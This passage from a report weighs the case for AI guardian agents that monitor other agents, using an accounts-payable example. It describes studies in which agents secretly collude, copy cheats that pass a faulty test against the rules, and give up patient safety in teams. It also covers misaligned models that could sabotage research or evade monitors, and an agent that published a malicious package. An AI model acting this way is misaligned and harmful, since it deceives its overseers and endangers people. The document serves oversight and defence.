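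Colluding agents may leave little trace in what they say to the rest of the group. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that held four rounds of public discussion and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option, but the colluders had secret instructions to push the other without anyone noticing. Groups of two or more colluders also had a private channel.

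In 57% of the 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The best classifier built from the agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Two language models that read the public discussion caught 10% and 25%. A better judge would not have helped much, because the discussion contained so little evidence.

The researchers therefore tested probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. The best probe caught 86% of attempts at the same false-positive rate, but this result was misleading. Every colluder had received a secret instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to follow it.

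To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They measured how often each probe gave a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen refuser, where 50% is chance. A probe trained by a previously published method did so 46% of the time. The best probe did so 100% of the time, but this fell to 61% when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

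They then gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to collude; 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices couldn't use the instruction as a shortcut, since every agent had received it. Before the vote, the probe detected 45% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 24% at 0.1%. If one group decision in 1,000 involved collusion, only about 4% of its alarms at the 1% setting would be correct. Its worst false alarms were for agents that coordinated honestly in private, and training on more examples of agents that had joined did not improve the probe.

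A probe could still be useful for detecting secret instructions, such as those a criminal has planted where the guardian can't read them. But the company would need access to its agents' activations, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. The study also used fairly small open models, and in most cases the researchers had told the agents to collude. On collusion that agents had developed themselves, the probe did no better than chance. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 89%, because those agents had discussed their plans openly. The agents' messages are therefore still worth reading, even though doing so would miss most of the secret attempts in this study.

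### Making collusion harder

Because collusion is so hard to detect, discouraging it may be better. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests borrowing methods that governments use against cartels. One is leniency for the first member to confess, which gives every member a reason to distrust the others. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. A platform for AI agents could likewise reward the first agent to report a scheme, or include agents whose job is to report one.

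There is little evidence that penalties would prevent collusion between language models. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which penalties almost eliminated collusion between pricing programs, but those were simple learning programs, not language models. A developer can also easily escape a penalty by copying or slightly altering the penalised agent. And agents are supposed to cooperate, so a system that punishes coordination too readily would interfere with useful work.

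A more modest remedy for the accounts department is to record the agents' actions in one place and have a guardian judge them together. A new supplier, an approval and a first payment within two days would be a good reason to call a clerk, even if each step looked correct. ORBIT's experiments did not include such a guardian, so its benefit against collusion is unproven.

### How cheating spreads

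Agents can also misbehave together without a secret plan, by copying one another. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade code written just to pass the test. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The first cheats appeared before agents had anything to copy. Some agents' instructions stated that the system accepted code that passed the tests, and this sentence explained much of the early cheating. Among agents working alone whose instructions included it, 30 of 68 cheated,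 compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions lacked it and whose record was empty.

In one experiment, rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then found the cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer controlled which submissions the system accepted, but not what other agents learned from the rejected ones. A payment guardian could have the same problem if it blocked an improper shortcut but left a description of it in notes that other agents use.

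Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. However, when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company can't assume that all of a developer's models will resist copying cheats.

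Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, mainly when the system had not yet accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had marked it as accepted. In an experiment with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. These results are some of the best evidence for the reporting agents that Idowu and colleagues propose, although they concern open cheating, not secret collusion.

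Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before acceptance. Correcting the record afterwards is less effective, as a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might work better, but Vaid leaves that for future research. All the tasks were programming problems of one kind, so the percentages may be quite different for invoices.

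### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A team can also produce a harmful result even when every agent does its assigned work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

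The teams gave up more safety than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or a team on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

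Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to fix the problem once they had found it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the recommender results less well. Staying within an assigned task is normally sensible, but here it meant that nobody took care of the whole system.

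Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work.

| Setup for the sepsis task | Gain in cases caught over an ordinary team |
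|---|---|
| Safety document | 15 points |
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |

The lead and the document seem to work differently. Teams with a lead tested the system and fixed problems more often, whereas the document made agents more cautious without making them test more. On the recommender, using both brought most models close to their single-agent results, but Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. A similar role, an independent ethics lead, also improved consulting proposals by teams running Opus 4.1. The study covered only Claude models, and the safer teams did worse on the business goal.

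The accounts department could apply this by making one agent responsible for the result of the whole payment process, with access to every agent's records and the power to stop a payment at any stage. The safety lead in the sepsis study was a member of the team, so a separate guardian might not do as well in that role. The guardian would at least need instructions to check the combined result, because reviewing each agent's part did not work in the study.

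## The case for using AI to watch AI

Guardians raise false alarms, share some of the agents' mistakes and never receive some of the actions that matter. Developers rely on them anyway, and several governments recommend them. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents act too fast and too often for people to review what they do.
2. Another AI system can recognise a useful share of their bad actions.
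3. Its mistakes differ enough from the agent's.
4. Someone acts on its verdicts.
5. Therefore, adding a guardian lowers the risk of harm.

### Whether people could do the reviewing

ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies accept that agents can outpace the people who monitor them. Singapore's government treats this as a separate risk. According to *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a summary of Singapore's guidance by the software company LatticeFlow, constant requests for approval lead to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion without checking it.

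But companies choose how fast their agents work. A company that can't keep up with its agent could slow it down, give it less to do or manage without it. Official guidance partly supports this objection. The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and suggest dropping some low-value processes instead of automating them. Singapore's framework notes that software with fixed steps suits some jobs better than an agent does.

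The objection is convincing for a small company. If a clerk needs five minutes to check an invoice, checking 60 a day takes five hours, and the company doesn't need a guardian agent. Checking 5,000 invoices a day would take about 52 clerks, and an AI developer with tens of millions of coding runs could not hire enough people at any price. Slowing those agents to the speed of human review would give up most of their value.

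A company can also reserve human approval for the riskiest actions. Singapore's framework lists payments among the irreversible actions that need human approval, but it recommends matching the level of approval to the risk. That would probably let a guardian handle a routine $4,200 bill from a known supplier.

### Whether a guardian recognises enough

AISI calls monitors a core approach to stopping an agent before it causes harm, but it considers the limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood and finds that models are becoming harder to monitor. It has also shown that one monitor's miss rate can vary a hundredfold depending on how testers generate the attacks. Nobody can therefore assume that a detection rate from one test will hold for next year's agents.

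However, a guardian doesn't need a high detection rate to be worth having. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is bad and costs $4,200, a clerk's check costs $21, and each verdict costs $0.02 in model use. With a false-positive rate of 1%, false alarms and model use cost about $0.23 per payment. The guardian pays for itself if

d × 0.001 × ($4,200 − $21) > $0.23

which is true for any detection rate d above about 5.5%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the minimum rises to about 26%. The calculation assumes that the clerk resolves every alarm correctly, but it leaves a lot of room for error.

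A monitor's average detection rate is less reassuring when a single miss could be disastrous. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes AI companies' concern that a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could sabotage research into AI risks. A monitor that detects 50% of attempts might still expose such a model eventually, since the model would have only about a 0.1% chance of getting through ten independent attempts unnoticed. But the first successful attempt might do the damage, and a model that has found a blind spot can use it again.

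Developers respond to weak detection by adding layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on a model's activations, then adds a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits better address AISI's doubts about invented attacks because they use real runs, but they reveal only what the auditors can recognise.

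### Whether its mistakes differ from the agent's

Extra layers of monitoring help only if they don't all miss problems in the same runs, so a guardian that shared all of its agent's blind spots would add nothing. AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and developers often build them from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

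A guardian that shares some of an agent's misunderstandings is less useful, but it still helps. Suppose a guardian caught 90% of bad actions in a test that used other companies' agents. With the company's own agent, the guardian shares the misunderstanding behind half of the bad actions and catches none of those. It still catches 90% of the rest, so its real detection rate is 45%, well above the minimum in the payment example. The greater danger is that the company keeps believing the 90% figure and relaxes its other checks.

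The company can also reduce the overlap, mainly by giving its guardians different records to check, as Zanolini's invoice experiments showed. The joint guidance recommends confirming critical details against several sources and using redundant agents that validate one another's work. The evidence is stronger for using several sources.

### Whether anyone acts on the verdicts

At AI companies that review transcripts after the event, monitors flag suspicious activity, and people decide whether it is concerning and how to respond. This process can fail even when the monitor works. For example, OpenAI's responders looked into the alert of 27 June 2026 and let the run continue. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more generally that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including its response to concerning behaviour,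 as on the model.

Software that automatically blocks a payment avoids this problem, at least until a person has to decide what to do with it. For decisions people still make, Singapore's framework recommends measuring how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take. A reviewer who never disagrees and answers in two seconds is probably not reading the requests. The framework also recommends giving reviewers short approval requests that state the risk, instead of raw logs.

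Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises companies to make sure they can halt an agent immediately. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that this may mean cutting the agent's access to the network and the underlying model, as well as stopping its process. The NCSC also suggests running experiments during office hours at first, when more people are available to respond. A company has more control over its response than over its guardian's blind spots, so this premise is the easiest of the four to make true.

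### When reassurance cancels the benefit

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the company keeps using its agents as before. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a month, and ten of them are bad and cost $4,200 each. The company adds a guardian that halves the average loss per payment. Reassured by the results, it lets the agent make three times as many payments, and its monthly losses rise from $42,000 to $63,000.

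| Situation | Payments per month | Bad payments made | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 10,000 | 10 | $42,000 |
| Guardian, same use | 10,000 | 5 | $21,000 |
| Guardian, three times the use | 30,000 | 15 | $63,000 |

The guardian works exactly as promised, yet total harm rises by half, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. More generally, if a guardian removes a share e of the harm per action and the company multiplies its number of actions by g, total harm falls only if

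g < 1 / (1 − e)

If a guardian halves the harm agents cause per task, a company can double its use of agents before total harm returns to its original level. With a 90% reduction, use can grow tenfold. The margin may be smaller in practice, because a company reassured by the guardian might also give its agents riskier tasks or dismiss the clerk who used to check the payments.

A defender of guardians can reply that the company also gets three times as much work done. If each payment saves $10 of a clerk's time, the company's monthly savings after losses rise from $58,000 to $237,000. The company would be right to expand if it bore all the losses itself, but the harm may fall on people who gain nothing from the extra work. Hugging Face, for example, got no benefit from OpenAI's evaluations.

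The factor of three is assumed, and relying more on a guardian can also reduce harm. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its guardian had stopped many more dangerous commands than human testers had. The thought experiment does show that a lower error rate alone can't prove a company is safer. The company should also track its total losses and increase the agent's work in steps. The joint guidance similarly recommends giving agents more autonomy in stages and returning to tighter limits after failures.

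### Who watches the guardian

A guardian is also software that can fail. It reads text written by strangers and may have access to confidential records, which makes it worth attacking. The six agencies warn that attackers can overload agentic systems by making them use up their computing power or memory, and the same attack can work on a guardian.

An overloaded guardian stops approving or rejecting actions. Singapore's framework recommends denying actions when the approval system fails, and the joint guidance advises agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to people. Stopping protects the money, but it lets an attacker halt all payments by overloading the guardian. The company therefore needs a manual procedure for urgent bills.

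If an AI agent needs a guardian because it can be wrong or misled, the guardian seems to need its own guardian for the same reason, and so on. Nadella's warning about "nested black boxes" describes this regress. Each added model makes the system more expensive without settling whether anyone should trust it. The regress ends only with a safeguard that people can check without relying on another AI system.

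| Stopping point | Why it can end the regress | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule engine | People can read and test every rule | Altered records and cases without a rule |
| Human audit of a random sample | The guardian doesn't choose what the auditor reads | Rare failures, and harm already done |
| Limited permissions | They cap the damage even if every verdict is wrong | Harm within the limits |
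| Outside evaluators | They don't answer to the people who built the guardian | Whatever the company keeps from them |

A rule engine suits anything a company can write down exactly, and planted notes had no effect on the one in Zanolini's study. For higher-risk actions, Singapore's framework also recommends safeguards of this kind over written instructions, and it recommends enforcing them in the tools themselves.

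Random audits show whether the guardian still works. Suppose a clerk checks 50 of each day's 1,000 payments with the suppliers. If the guardian broke down and 20 payments a day were bad, the clerk would have about a 64% chance of finding one on the first day and a 99% chance within a working week. If only one payment a day was bad, the chance would be 5% a day. The clerk would take 20 working days on average to find one, and the company would have lost about $84,000 by then.

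Of these safeguards, only permissions limit the loss without anyone having to recognise a bad payment. If the payment system releases no more than $20,000 a day to accounts added in the past month, a fraud that relies on new accounts can cost at most $100,000 in five days, even if the guardian approves everything. The limit has to hold whatever the agent does, so the joint guidance recommends that agents be unable to change their own privileges or write to the logs. According to Turner, the NCSC advises giving agents credentials that expire as soon as possible and, where possible, having separate software insert them so that the agent never holds them.

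The same principle applies to the guardian. If it can hold payments but not create or release them, an attacker who takes it over can delay the company's payments but can't steal money through the guardian alone.

An accounts department should probably set the permissions first, use a rule engine for whatever it can write rules for, and audit a sample of the rest. It needs outside evaluators less than AI developers do, because its bank statements and suppliers will eventually reveal many mistakes. Without outside evaluators, AI developers judge their own monitors, and a failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

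### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, leaders of the most advanced AI companies committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), also from GovAI, recommends that these evaluators examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment. It also recommends that the assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

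Evaluators can end the regress only if the company can't control what they find. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who have no other significant business with the company and whose pay doesn't depend on their findings. The signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged staff, protection from retaliation, and the freedom to publish, apart from temporary redactions for reasons such as security and privacy. They see embedded evaluation as an addition to other outside oversight, not a replacement.

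OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, including during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. METR has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors, following an earlier stress test.

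Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which would show readers where the evidence has gaps but not what is missing.

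### What evaluators should test

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models covertly work against their developers, favours evaluations in which a developer makes a specific safety claim and evaluators try to verify or refute it. On 19 November, monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, proposed six such claims about monitoring. Together they address whether a company would notice an agent subverting its monitors and disclose the incident properly. The first three concern coverage, capability and trust.

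| Claim | Example of a finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Coverage: monitors operate wherever the company uses AI agents internally | A group of agents whose activity no monitor reads |
| Capability: the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment | A realistic simulation that raises no alarm |
| Trust: the monitors are trusted | A monitor that conceals an agent's misconduct |

A rogue internal deployment is a model that runs inside the company but outside its developer's control. The coverage claim is the easiest to test, because evaluators can compare a list of the company's agents with a list of its monitors. OpenAI would have failed this test in July 2026, when its AI monitors did not cover the ExploitGym runs.

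Capability is much harder to establish, because the result depends on which simulated attacks the evaluators choose. In research on controlling AI systems, a "trusted" model is usually one that people have good grounds to believe won't work against them. A company needs evidence that its monitor is both capable and trusted, because a weak monitor might miss a rogue agent and an untrusted one might recognise it but not report it.

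Apollo's proposal deliberately leaves out sandboxes, blocking and other ways to contain an incident. A company could therefore satisfy all six claims and still detect a theft too late to prevent it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Publishing the results would help with the last problem, since customers and regulators could then act on findings that the company ignores.

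### Who answers when a guardian fails

A guardian can't pay compensation or lose its job, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its mistakes, and it may be hard to tell which one. The joint guidance describes several agents that together approve payments and produce a wrong result. Each agent makes only part of the decision and the logs are in different places, so nobody can easily establish which component was at fault. A guardian is one more component that could be at fault, possibly from another vendor.

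The six agencies therefore advise companies to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. The NCSC recommends that named people or groups be responsible for what agents do in higher-risk uses. Under Singapore's framework, senior decision-makers set the agent's goals and permitted uses, product teams test and monitor it, security teams handle the guardrails and red teaming, and users report problems. The framework also recommends contracts that state what each supplier of models and tools must provide.

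In the accounts department, the finance director might be responsible for the decision to let an agent make payments, while a named manager is responsible for setting the guardian's threshold and reviewing what it misses. If the guardian then approves a fraudulent payment, the contract may determine who pays for the loss, but the director can't simply blame the vendor, because the director decided to rely on the guardian.

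Insurance may not cover the loss either. Hinton (2026), in *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away*, an article for the insurance industry, revives Erin Kenneally's 2025 question of whether a company's network security policy would pay if customers sued because its AI agents had broken into systems or destroyed data. The question is no longer hypothetical. In an evaluation that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies examining suspicious software. A company that uses agents should ask its insurer about this coverage before an incident occurs.

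### What the law requires and what authorities advise

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, in effect the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must also report serious incidents and protect their models against attack. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

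The duty falls on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not on a business that merely uses their models to pay invoices. Article 55 also doesn't require anyone to use a guardian agent. The other three documents are advice, and not following them doesn't in itself break any law.

| Document | Status | Testing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Documented adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Tracking and reporting of serious incidents |
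| Joint guidance by six agencies, May 2026 | Advice | Red teaming and trials in a sandbox before use | A second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and several independent monitors |
| Singapore's framework, version 1.5, June 2026 | Advice | Regular red teaming, including prompt injection, and tests of whole groups of agents | Agents that monitor other agents in real time |
| UK NCSC interim guidance | Advice, until formal guidance replaces it | Threat modelling and regular checks of the sandbox | Near-real-time access to transcripts and network records |

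The joint guidance and Singapore's framework both recommend using one agent to check another, but only as one control among many. The NCSC warns against relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards, and suggests adding classifiers, deterministic checks and other technical controls where a failure would be too damaging. None of the three authorities treats a guardian agent as a substitute for limited permissions or human responsibility.

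Advice can still have legal consequences. A customer may write it into a contract, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A company that departs from the guidance should therefore record its reasons, especially if it lets an agent make payments on the guardian's approval alone.
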